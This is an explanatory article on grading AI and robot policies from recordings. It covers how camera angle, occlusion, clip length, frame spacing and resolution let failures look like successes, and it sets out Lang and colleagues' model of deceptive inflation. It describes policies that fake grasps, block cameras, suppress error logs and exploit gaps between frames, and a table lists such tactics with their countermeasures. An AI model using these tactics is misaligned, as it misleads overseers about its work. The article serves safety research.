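# Grading AI behaviour from recordings: limited viewpoints and false success

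## What does a person judge when grading an AI from a recording?

A person grading an AI system from a recording judges what the system did by watching footage, such as a clip of a robot arm or a capture of a computer screen. Developers use these judgments to measure how good the system is and to train it by rewarding whatever the grader approved of. The grader must decide whether something happened, such as whether the gripper picked up the cup, using only the footage. The footage is often good enough, but when it isn't, a failed attempt can look successful. Such an attempt is a *false success*, and in training it receives the same reward as a real one.

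A *policy* is the learned rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. One run of the policy is an *execution*, which roboticists usually call a "rollout" or "trajectory". The *grader* is the person or model that judges the execution. *Ground truth* is what actually happened, which someone has to check without relying on the grader's recording, such as by reading the simulator's internal state or walking up to the table to look.

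### Learning from pairs of clips

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. Arcade games have a built-in score, but tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg don't, and a rough formula for "clean" tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind let people supply the goal by choosing between short videos of the policy's behaviour. Others had already learned rewards from human ratings, but the 2017 team made the idea work with large neural networks and hard tasks. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard step in training chatbots.

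The loop has three parts, which run at the same time. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted reward. Software cuts pairs of short clips from these runs and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip of each pair. A second neural network, the *reward model*, trains on all the choices so far and produces the predicted reward.

To turn choices into scores, the reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip and adds these up to a total, R. It then treats the person's choice as a matter of probability:

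P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives clip 1 a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the choices people made, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Most graders were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and needed three to five seconds to compare each pair. Christiano and colleagues collected about 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The best-known demonstration was a one-legged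 simulated robot that learned to do backflips. The benchmark had no reward formula for this task, so the robot learned from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves.

People saw very little of what the policies did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment; Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. The reward model extrapolated to everything else, which made the method practical but also means that a mistake about a few seconds of footage can set the reward for many hours of behaviour.

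The contractors were told to judge only the clip, not the execution it came from. The robot instructions read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Atari graders were to ignore how the player had got into its situation, and to count a clip that began after the player's death as average play. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning violent effort at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because viewers cannot see torque. That was sensible for a benchmark, though on a real robot large torques would still wear out the motor.

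### Who is at the scene and who has only the video

By 2025 and 2026 the practice had spread well beyond simulated hoppers, and the person judging was sometimes present and sometimes not. In *RoboArena* (2025), a distributed test of general-purpose robot policies, the evaluator is present, rearranges the objects, sets the task and runs two policies without knowing which they are. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote system for tests on real robots, with standardised hardware, lighting and scene resets, so a policy's developers need not be in the room when it runs. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), participants watch short clips of two simulated robots side by side, after a qualifying quiz on which they must get eight out of ten pairs right. For *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), people rated four videos per task from 1 to 5.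 *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) concerns software agents that operate a computer, for which the natural recording is one of the screen.

A *world model* here means a video generator that predicts what the cameras would show if a robot carried out the policy's actions, so there is no real scene that a grader could have watched in person. Annotators for *SC3-Eval* (2026) scored real and generated executions in random order, all at the same resolution so that picture size would not reveal the source. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot policies, points out that grading a generated video requires judging both whether the task succeeded and whether the real robot would have ended the same way. If the generator shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would have slipped, the policy looks better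 than it is, and a grader can't determine from the video alone whether the real grasp would have succeeded.

Wan and colleagues also describe people who watch a robot live and take over the controls when it is about to go wrong. Whatever the role, people's verdicts are usually used to train a cheaper automated grader, so their judgments and blind spots affect grading far beyond the footage they watched.

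### The observation channel

The *observation channel* is everything that determines what the grader sees of an event: camera position, number of views, clip length, frame rate, resolution and playback speed. These settings vary widely. The robot graders of 2017 saw clips a second and a half long. The automated grader in *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) judges 30-second generated executions from three views, two fixed and one on the robot's wrist. The one in *OSCAR* (2026) gets 32 still frames at 512 by 288 pixels, so it misses anything that happens between two frames.

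The person grades a recording, but the policy acts on input from its own sensors. In the 2017 robot tasks, the reward model also took the policy's observations and actions as input, while the person watched a rendered clip. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mismatch mathematically. Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that the human grader sees the full state of the world. In the paper's model, the grader sees only observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and scores the footage by averaging the value of each possibility, weighted by how likely the grader thinks it is. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and a clip leaves the grader 80% confident that the gripper is holding the cup. The grader then scores the clip 0.8. If the gripper is empty, the grader has overestimated the execution by 0.8 without making any error in reasoning.

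### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Graders go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. With *missing evidence*, the recording does not show the deciding fact. Someone has to change the recording, because more time or a second grader with the same footage will not help. With *misread evidence*, the fact is on the screen, but the grader gets it wrong through haste or unfamiliarity with the task. Slower playback, practice or a second opinion may be enough.

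In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. With real human feedback, the 2017 method never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. Perhaps the clips left out context that graders needed, or showed it too quickly. Showing the same clips again with unlimited time would have distinguished between these explanations.

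The 2017 interface had a "can't tell" button that dropped the comparison from the data. The button helps only if the grader notices that something is missing, and the Atari instructions asked people to use it as little as possible. In the pendulum task, where the pendulum could leave the picture, graders were told to prefer a pendulum that was in view and still upright over one they could not see. That is reasonable guidance, and it shows that even careful designers must decide how graders should treat what they can't see.

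Grading errors also differ in whether they depend on what the policy does. Christiano and colleagues assumed that graders answer at random 10% of the time, so even when one clip is obviously better, they choose the worse one 5% of the time. No behaviour makes these random errors more likely, so a policy can't learn to exploit them. They average out over enough comparisons, and their main effect is to increase the amount of data needed.

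The effect is different when a particular behaviour causes the error. One of the 2017 policies moved a simulated hand between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it, and a grader who approves that once will probably approve it again. More comparisons from the same camera then reinforce the reward model's error. Missing or misread evidence can cause such errors but doesn't always. Much depends on what the grader assumes about the things the recording doesn't show. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that can hide error messages. If the person takes a log without errors as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide them, but it would have no incentive to do so if the person took such a log as a sign of failure.

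### In what sense this is deception

OpenAI wrote in 2017 of policies that "trick the evaluators", and later writers often call this deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require intention. They apply it to the simulated hand, while saying that the behaviour arose from the structure of the training set-up and that the system was not aware of a human evaluator.

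This departs from ordinary usage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical account, on which to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, with or without words (a feint in sport qualifies). In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers who use mental language too freely will mistake errors for schemes, as enthusiasts in the 1970s mistook the signing of apes for grammar. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the point with two coin flips. One determines whether a system announces an insider trade, and the other whether it announces that it will admit to the trade. The output looks deceptive a quarter of the time, but the coins don't favour false reports for their power to mislead. Shkolnikov accepts Park and colleagues' definition for sorting risks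 but finds it too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

The reply is that the person at the screen ends up with the same false belief either way, and the policy gets the same reward. Park and colleagues add that the false beliefs in their cases are not a coincidence. This seems right for grading from recordings, and it makes the coins a poor comparison. The coins landed by chance, but training made the hovering hand more frequent because graders mistook it for a grasp. The false belief is therefore one of the causes of the behaviour, even though no plan was involved.

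Some definitions of intent come close to covering even this case. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Ward and colleagues, 2026) counts an outcome as intended if it is the reason the agent chose one policy over another. If the grader's approval were guaranteed in advance, hovering in front of the ball would lose its advantage, so the approval looks intended by this test. But the training algorithm chose the policy, and the two camps would dispute whether that choice counts as the agent's own. Calling the behaviour "deception" in Park and colleagues' sense leaves that question open and means only that the effect occurs regularly.

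Intent would start to matter in practice if someone moved the camera. A policy that tracked what the grader could see would change its pose to suit the new view, while one that had only learned a pose that looks right from one angle would keep using it, and the new view would show that the pose was wrong. The 2017 experiments give no evidence of such tracking, although further training with the new camera could well produce a new pose without it.

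## How do camera angle, clip length and resolution let a failure look like a success?

The best-known case of a policy benefiting from the camera's position is a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and very little about it is public. OpenAI described it in a few lines of a 2017 post, with a short animation of the hand between the camera and the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help graders estimate depth, and reported that this addressed the problem.

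The paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention the case. Its eight simulated robot tasks involve moving, reaching and balancing but not picking anything up, so its figures for clip length and number of comparisons may not apply to the grasping task. Neither the post nor the paper reports how many training runs ended with a hovering hand, or how many comparisons graders got wrong before someone noticed. They also don't report a success rate for grasping once the lines were in place, or any test of the lines with another camera position or task. A policy that loses reward for hovering might learn to grasp, or it might find a pose that looks right even against the lines. OpenAI's account suggests that the policy learned to grasp but gives no measurements.

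Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the case among 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Many of the anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, but this one comes from the 2017 publications and adds no data. They attribute the failure to graders watching from a single perspective. That seems right, though OpenAI's researchers fixed it by adding information to the existing view rather than adding a second camera.

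### Few later cases

Well-documented later cases with human graders or real robots are scarce. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a case with both. People scrolled through recordings of a real robot arm and drew a curve showing how near it was to finishing its task, such as stacking a green block on a red one. A reward model learned from these curves. Early policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for undesired behaviour that the reward model scored highly. A person then scored some of the recordings that showed this behaviour, and the team retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task. Since more labels from the same kind of footage fixed the problem, people could presumably see the failures, and the reward model had extrapolated wrongly. The robot's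 cell had six cameras, and the team did not trace any delusion to a camera's position.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, using rewards from models that watch video. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 did the grading, many policies earned high scores but almost never succeeded. The researchers reviewed 100 executions by hand and classified the errors. For GPT-5, 42% of the failures came from the model inferring a success that the footage contradicted, for instance by mistaking a covered object for a lifted one or a nearby gripper for a grasp. Each percentage rests on a small number of cases because the 100 executions were spread over several graders.

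In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a drawer-opening policy in simulation, using a reward model that receives eight frames per execution, and then tested the policy on a real robot arm. The robot succeeded more often than before training, but the share of trials in which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. A better camera would probably not have helped, because the frames already show which drawer is open and the reward model misread them.

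The 2017 hand is therefore the one well-known case in which a policy's position relative to the camera fooled human graders, and it happened in simulation. The lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, because anyone who grades from the recording alone will by definition miss a false success, and few teams check independently. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that test sets drawn from ordinary robot footage do not label the cases that lack a *decisive view*, one that shows the fact on which success depends.

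### Depth: what a single camera cannot separate

The geometry behind the hovering hand is simple. In an ideal camera, a point in the scene lands in the picture according to

image position = focal length × sideways position / depth

Depth is a point's distance from the camera along the direction the camera points. If a point's depth and its sideways distance from the centre line both double, its position in the image stays the same. All points along one line of sight therefore appear at the same spot, so the image alone does not determine how far away any of them is.

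The same rule applies to sizes. A gripper 3 cm wide at a depth of 0.5 m has an image width of 0.06 times the focal length (3/50). So does an object 6 cm wide at a depth of 1 m (6/100). If the two are lined up, the gripper exactly covers the object in the image, even though they are half a metre apart.

A grader who knew the gripper would probably notice that one, because the gripper would look twice as wide as it should at the object's distance. Smaller misses are much harder to spot this way. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and covers 1 m of the scene at the object's depth of 1 m. A 3 cm gripper at that depth is 6.7 pixels wide. If it stops 5 cm short of the object, it is 7.1 pixels wide. The robot has missed by more than the width of its gripper, but the gripper looks only about a third of a pixel wider.

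People can also judge depth from shadows and from lines on a table or floor, which converge with distance. OpenAI's white lines from 2017 may have worked this way, though OpenAI did not explain the geometry. Motion is probably the best cue, because a grasped object moves with the hand, while an object behind a hovering hand stays where it is. A policy that keeps the hand still removes that cue, and a motionless hand looks unremarkable in a clip lasting a second or two. Simple simulated scenes often have fewer depth cues than a real kitchen, so the 2017 failure may have been easier to produce in simulation than it would be on film.

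A second camera can turn the missing depth into something visible. Imagine moving around the object by some angle, while keeping the camera pointed at it. A gap *g* that lay along the first line of sight now appears as a sideways shift:

visible shift ≈ g × sin(angle)

For a 5 cm gap, a camera 10 degrees away shows a shift of about 9 mm. At 30 degrees the shift is 2.5 cm, and at 90 degrees it is the full 5 cm. In the 224-pixel picture, 9 mm comes to two pixels and 5 cm to eleven. Two cameras mounted almost side by side therefore give a grader little more than one camera does, even though the footage nominally has two views. (Human eyes manage with less than 4 degrees between them at a distance of one metre, but the brain fuses the two images and compares them very finely. Someone glancing between two small clips does nothing of the sort.)

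At 180 degrees the sine is zero again, so a camera on the opposite side of the table shows no sideways shift from which to judge the size of the gap. It may still show that the object is sitting in the open with the hand somewhere behind it.

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used real cameras to measure how much the camera view matters, though for controlling a robot rather than grading one. Their robot arm had to find and grip a surgical thread trailing from a silicone pad. They trained four kinds of policy with one camera on the arm and another at the side, then trained each again with only one of the cameras, and ran every version 20 times.

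With both cameras, the gripper stopped short of the thread or overshot it in 20–35% of attempts, depending on the policy. Without the side camera, these depth errors rose to 40–65%. Without the arm camera, depth errors stayed at 20–30%, but misses to the left or right rose from 0–25% to 30–45% of attempts. As the projection rule predicts, the side camera was better for measuring depth and the arm camera for measuring left-right position. With both views, the best policy still made depth errors in a fifth of its attempts, and more demonstrations did not remove the problem, because a thin thread with little contrast is hard to locate from any angle.

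A human grader might do better than these policies, because the grader only has to decide whether the gripper has the thread and can wait to see whether the thread moves. The experiment does show that information is lost without the side view, but it would take a test with people to find out how much they can recover from other cues.

### Occlusion: when something is in the way

Depth ambiguity can mislead a grader even when everything is in plain view. Occlusion misleads when one object hides the deciding fact behind it. The 2017 hand probably combined the two, because it blocked the view of where its fingers should have met the object, and its distance from the object was hard to judge. White lines help only with distance. If the hand had been at the right depth but its fingers had not quite closed behind the object, the lines would have made the failure look more like a success.

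The closer an obstruction is to the thing it hides, the further a second camera must move to see past it. Suppose a flat gripper 3 cm wide is directly in front of the point of interest, and the camera is far enough away that its lines of sight are nearly parallel. To see the point, the camera has to move round by an angle whose tangent is half the gripper's width divided by the gap between the gripper and the point. That angle is about 17 degrees for a gap of 5 cm and 56 degrees for a gap of 1 cm. A modest second angle can therefore expose a crude imitation of a grasp, where the gripper stops well short of the object, but a gripper right up against the object hides the contact from a much wider range of directions.

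Some tasks depend on details that no outside camera can see, such as the end of a peg inside a hole or the pads of a closed gripper. A wrist camera gets closer, but the gripper can block its view too, as Schroeder and colleagues observed in several of their failures. Grading these tasks may require evidence other than images, such as the weight on the wrist, the force between the fingers, or whether a part comes loose when tugged.

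Occlusion can also make a failure look like a success. When a robot lifts a cube off a table, the cube disappears from its old place in the picture, but it also disappears when the arm moves in front of it. The general-purpose graders that Schroeder and colleagues tested sometimes treated a hidden cube as a lifted one. A careful person would ask where the cube had gone, but could find out only if the footage continued until the arm moved away.

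*MONA* (2025), a paper on training methods that discourage multi-step exploits, includes a toy game designed so that an agent can score more by blocking the camera. The agent moves on a small grid, usually four squares by four, and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends as soon as it records a box going in. The agent can first park a box in the camera's line of sight, push in the rest, and then push in the parked box. With two boxes, this earns two points instead of one, minus a small penalty per step. Under the designers' intended scoring, the second box cancels the first, so the total is zero. Because the designers built the loophole into the game, the example shows why blocking a view can raise the score, but not how often a robot would discover the trick.

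### Before the clip starts and after it ends

A robot may set a cup on the edge of a shelf, where it stays for two seconds and then tips over. If the recording stops one second after the gripper lets go, the placement looks successful. A sharper image or a second camera would help only if it showed how badly the cup was balanced. Liang and colleagues test for this separately, using runs in which the robot achieves the required condition and later loses it.

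A clip can also start too late to show a failure. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need examples of bad behaviour, describes a robot that moves an object but topples a blue bowl on the way. The last few seconds of footage might still show the bowl on its side, and a grader who knew it had been upright would mark the robot down. If the arm had hit the bowl without knocking it over, those seconds would not show the collision. They also would not show whether the arm had passed too close to a person's face earlier in the task.

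In both cases, the footage needed depends on whether the failure leaves a trace. A broken plate stays broken, so any later view of it will show the failure. A near miss, a forbidden touch or a dropped object that the robot picks up again has to be recorded as it happens. Recording only the end state is reasonable for "put the cup on the shelf", provided the recording is made late enough, but much less reasonable for "put the cup on the shelf without touching the vase".

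Training can sometimes correct such failures even when clips are short. In the 2017 method, one clip might show the cup standing on the edge while another showed it falling, and a grader could penalise the fall. The policy's reward covered the whole run, so the fall would still lower its total. A recording that always stops at the same early point is worse, because no grader ever sees the fall.

A short clip will probably miss any particular moment of an execution. If an execution lasts 20 seconds and someone cuts one 1.5-second clip from it at random, a sudden event near the middle falls inside the clip about 8% of the time (1.5 divided by the 18.5 seconds of possible starting points). Many clips together will cover the event, but they can't easily show a failure that depends on how two moments relate. Suppose a robot must return each tool to the slot it came from, and it swaps two of them.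 Taking the tools out and putting them away each look fine separately, so only someone who watches both will notice the swap.

Christiano and colleagues kept their clips short because longer ones take graders more time. They found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent a while working out what was happening; beyond that, viewing time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. This uses graders' time efficiently, but it has no connection to how long a bad action takes to show its consequences.

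Graders can also mistake an unfinished task for a finished one even when a longer video is available. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a model that handles both images and text to judge from video whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had picked up a nut but not yet fitted it onto a peg. They then trained a policy on these judgements in five separate runs. The policy's predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. A person given a clip that ended at the pick-up would be in a worse position, because the footage would not show whether the nut ever reached the peg.

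### Between the frames

Automated graders often receive only a few frames of a video. The reward model in the drawer experiment received eight. *D&A* (2026), which tests reward models on recordings of a two-armed robot, mentions another benchmark that cuts videos to eight frames. *D&A* keeps one frame in every 60, with a minimum of eight, to preserve small visual details. If the original footage ran at 30 frames per second, longer videos would still have two seconds between the frames kept.

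The executions recorded by Cabi and colleagues lasted up to 20 seconds. Spreading eight frames over that time gives a spacing of about 2.5 seconds. If an object slips for half a second at a random moment, the chance that a frame falls within the slip is

duration of the event / gap between frames = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2

So the chance that any frame shows the slip is about one in five. With 32 frames, as in the OSCAR grader described earlier, the frames would be 0.625 seconds apart and the chance would rise to four in five. To be certain of showing the slip, the frames would have to be at most half a second apart, which takes about 40 frames here.

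This calculation assumes that the slip is equally likely at any moment, but a trained policy may repeat nearly the same motion each time. If the frames come at 5 and 7.5 seconds and the slip always happens between 6 and 6.5, no frame will show it, however many executions the grader sees. Choosing the frame times at random brings the chance back to one in five for each execution. Over ten executions, the grader would then have an 89% chance of seeing the slip at least once, although the frames would still miss it in about eight of the ten failures.

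A grader that gets the frame may still misread it. A still picture of a cup 2 cm above a table could show the cup moving up or down. The grader needs at least one more frame, close enough in time to show which way the cup is moving.

Schroeder and colleagues found that a grader can also miss real progress, because brief events such as first contact, the release of a latch or the press of a button may fall between the moments at which it examines the scene. Such missed events were the main error in 34% of the reviewed failures of their own video grader, SOLE-R1, compared with 14–19% for the three general-purpose models. If the grader overlooks a success during training, the policy learns more slowly or not at all, whereas if the grader overlooks a slip, it rewards the behaviour that contained the slip.

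Ordinary video at 30 frames per second has gaps of only a thirtieth of a second between frames. For most robot tasks, that is short enough to record the event, but a person watching may have trouble noticing it. Slower playback may help them notice it, but it cannot show what happened between frames.

### Details smaller than a pixel

When a scene 1 m wide is shown on an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for image-recognition networks, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm. A 3 mm gap between a finger and an object is then two-thirds of a pixel wide. Each pixel records an average of the light that reaches it, so a black gap between two white surfaces might show up as a grey line. But if the background seen through the gap is close in colour to the finger, or the gap straddles two pixels, the difference may be too faint to notice.

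As a rule of thumb, a gap needs to be about two pixels wide to show up reliably. A 3 mm gap therefore needs 1.5 mm per pixel, or about 670 pixels across the metre. For a scene of this size, the 1280-pixel-wide videos in *D&A* would give 0.8 mm per pixel, which is more than enough. The 84-pixel images that the 2017 reward model received for Atari games would give 12 mm per pixel. These figures hold at only one distance. By the projection rule, an object twice as far away spans half as many pixels, so a gap that is just visible in the foreground is lost at the back of the table.

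The resolution that matters is the one at which the grader sees the recording. A laboratory may film in high definition and then shrink the video to fit an automated grader, or tile four small clips on one screen for a human grader. Enlarging the shrunken video afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail.

In many assembly tasks, a small gap separates success from failure. A memory module that sits a millimetre too high in its slot looks installed but does not work. *PAKT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from physical guidance, uses an image classifier to decide when an insertion has succeeded. The training labels came from a person who operated the robot and held down a button during successful frames, and who had better access to the scene than the classifier would have. The researchers deliberately included parts that were only partly inserted, sitting unevenly or touching the wrong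 slot among the roughly 3,000 negative frames per task, and they report that these near misses make false positives less common. Such training helps when the evidence is visible but easy to misread, but it cannot help when a fully seated part and a nearly seated part produce the same pixels.

Some changes barely alter the picture at any practical resolution. Schroeder and colleagues mention a switch whose setting matters even though moving it changes hardly any pixels. A close-up might show the switch, but recording whether its lamp came on would usually be easier.

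Compression removes more detail. Common video formats save space by discarding faint, fine variation within small blocks of the picture and by storing many frames as changes from neighbouring frames. A narrow, low-contrast gap is the kind of detail that is lost first. Most consumer formats also store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. In the 224-pixel example, each colour sample would cover about 9 mm, so a red wire could blur into a green board of similar brightness even where a black wire on white would stay visible.

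Motion blur increases with exposure time, which is how long the camera gathers light for each frame. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 17 mm in a thirtieth of a second, so its edges smear across almost four pixels. An exposure of one five-hundredth of a second reduces the smear to 1 mm, well under a pixel, but the scene needs much more light. Many simulators render frames without motion blur, so developers who first test a grader on simulated footage may not see blur until they film a real robot.

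### The openings side by side

These limits can combine. In a small picture, a 5 cm gap seen from a second camera at 10 degrees appears as a two-pixel shift, which compression may then remove. The 2017 hand is a documented example of the first row below and probably of the second. The other rows describe behaviour that the geometry and timing would allow. Whether training would produce it depends on how often a policy tries something similar and how much reward the policy gets for it.

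| Part of the observation channel | What it can hide | What a policy could learn to do | Added observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single camera angle | Distance along the line of sight | Stop short of an object while lined up with it | A view from about 90 degrees to the side, or a depth sensor |
| Blocked line of sight | Contact behind a hand, arm or other object | Hold the arm where it covers the point of contact | A view from an unblocked side; grip force or weight where no such view exists |
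| Edge of the picture | Anything outside the frame | Push fallen or spilled objects out of shot | A wider view of the whole work area |
| Early end of the clip | A result that does not last | Balance an object just long enough | Several more seconds of footage after the robot lets go |
| Late start of the clip | Broken rules that leave no trace | Take a forbidden shortcut first, then finish neatly | The complete execution from its starting position |
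| Widely spaced frames | Short slips and touches, and the direction of movement | Drop an object and pick it up again between frames | More frames, or frames at unpredictable times |
| Low resolution | Small gaps and incomplete insertion | Stop a few millimetres early | A close-up of the contact, or a test of whether the part works |
| Heavy compression | Faint edges and small differences in colour | Leave errors where they have little contrast | The original, less compressed recording |
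| Long exposure | Detail on fast-moving parts | Rush through the step that would look wrong | A shorter exposure with stronger lighting |

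## Why does training push a policy toward what the grader cannot see?

When a camera hides the fact that decides whether a task succeeded, training pushes a policy toward hidden failure only if that failure scores better than an honest attempt. The score depends on what the grader concluded from the recording, so two executions that produce the same recording get the same score, whatever happened in the room. Training therefore favours the most reliable way of producing a good recording, and faking success is often more reliable than achieving it. Lang and colleagues formalised this reasoning in definitions and theorems that can be used to calculate when faking scores better and what it would take to stop it.

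### True return and apparent return

An execution *s* passes through a series of states of the world, such as "gripper open above the cup" and then "cup in the air". Each state earns a reward according to what the grader really wants. The sum of these rewards is the execution's true return, G(s).

The grader sees only a recording, O(s), and averages over the executions that could lie behind it, each weighted by its probability under the grader's belief, B:

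G_obs(s) = sum over possible executions s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

G_obs is the return as the grader sees it, such as the 0.8 for the cup that may or may not be in the gripper. The grader's belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, so the model covers both gullible and suspicious graders.

A policy's executions vary, so its true performance, J, is the average of G over them, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Standard RLHF treats people's choices as comparisons of executions, but people are comparing recordings. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs (plus a constant that makes no difference), and the policy that does best in training is the one with the highest J_obs. The same policy does best under direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

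The grader can be wrong in either direction. An execution's *overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher than the reference policy's.
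- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true performance are both lower than the reference policy's.

Overjustification counts as a fault because producing evidence of good work can take more effort than the evidence is worth, even though graders usually welcome it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest of the hour could have gone to planning.

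### Why winning on appearance requires one of these faults

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given execution always produces the same recording. Suppose one policy has the highest possible apparent performance but is not truly the best, and another is truly the best but does not have the highest apparent performance. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

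The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any policy, the gap between appearance and truth equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Suppose the best policy has a true return of 10 but the grader scores it 8, while the trained policy has a true return of 6 but the grader scores it 9. The grading error is −2 for the best policy and +3 for the trained one, a shift of 5 in the trained policy's favour. Such a shift can only occur if the grader overestimates the trained policy more than the best one, underestimates it less, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this as an inequality, in which a worse policy can score higher only if the grading error shifts in its favour by at least as much as it loses in true return. Here the shift is 5 and the loss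 is 4.

The theorem follows from its definitions alone, so it holds for any belief the grader might have. For the same reason, it describes only what a bad outcome must look like, not how often training ends in one or how bad it will be. A policy that the grader overestimates also isn't necessarily a poor choice. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the trained policy looks better than it is and is still the best one available.

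Economists have studied a related effect, in which workers with several duties shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom proved this in 1991, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on their proof. By this argument, a robot graded on film has no reason to spare its motors, because the grader cannot see the torque. This neglect does not depend on a false belief, since it would occur even if the grader knew that the film leaves torque out.

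### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with a software agent whose grader sees only a log of messages. In one task the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 in total, installing CUDA successfully is worth 11, and trying and failing is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. If it does so and the installation fails, the outcome is worth −5 in the main experiments, because the user dislikes having the failure hidden. The log, however, looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

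Suppose the installation works half the time. Attempting it openly is worth 3.5 on average, and attempting it with errors suppressed is worth 3. Suppose also that a grader who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The silent log then scores −2, halfway between 1 and −5. An open failure scores −4, so suppressing errors looks like the better policy, averaging 4.5 against 3.5. The open attempt scores higher only if the grader is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

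That much suspicion causes a different problem when the installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the driver, but with a grader who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping scores −4.4 and an open attempt scores −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. Standard training never favours stopping when the chance of success is above zero but below a third, however suspicious the grader is. An attempt with errors suppressed either visibly succeeds or leaves the same silent log as stopping, so it always looks better to the grader than stopping does.

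In the other task, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as skipping the step. The agent can turn on verbose logging to show that the installation worked, but the user dislikes the clutter. The agent learns to skip NumPy if the grader takes silence as a sign of success, and to turn on verbose logging if the grader doesn't. It never learns to install NumPy quietly, as the user wants, because skipping the step also leaves no message and avoids the risk of a visible error.

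The table gives the results of Lang and colleagues' experiments. The fourth column covers a version of training, discussed below, that takes the grader's belief into account.

| Task and chance that the installation works | Grader's reading of a silent log | Standard training | Training that models the grader's belief | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Attempt openly |
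| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempt openly | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

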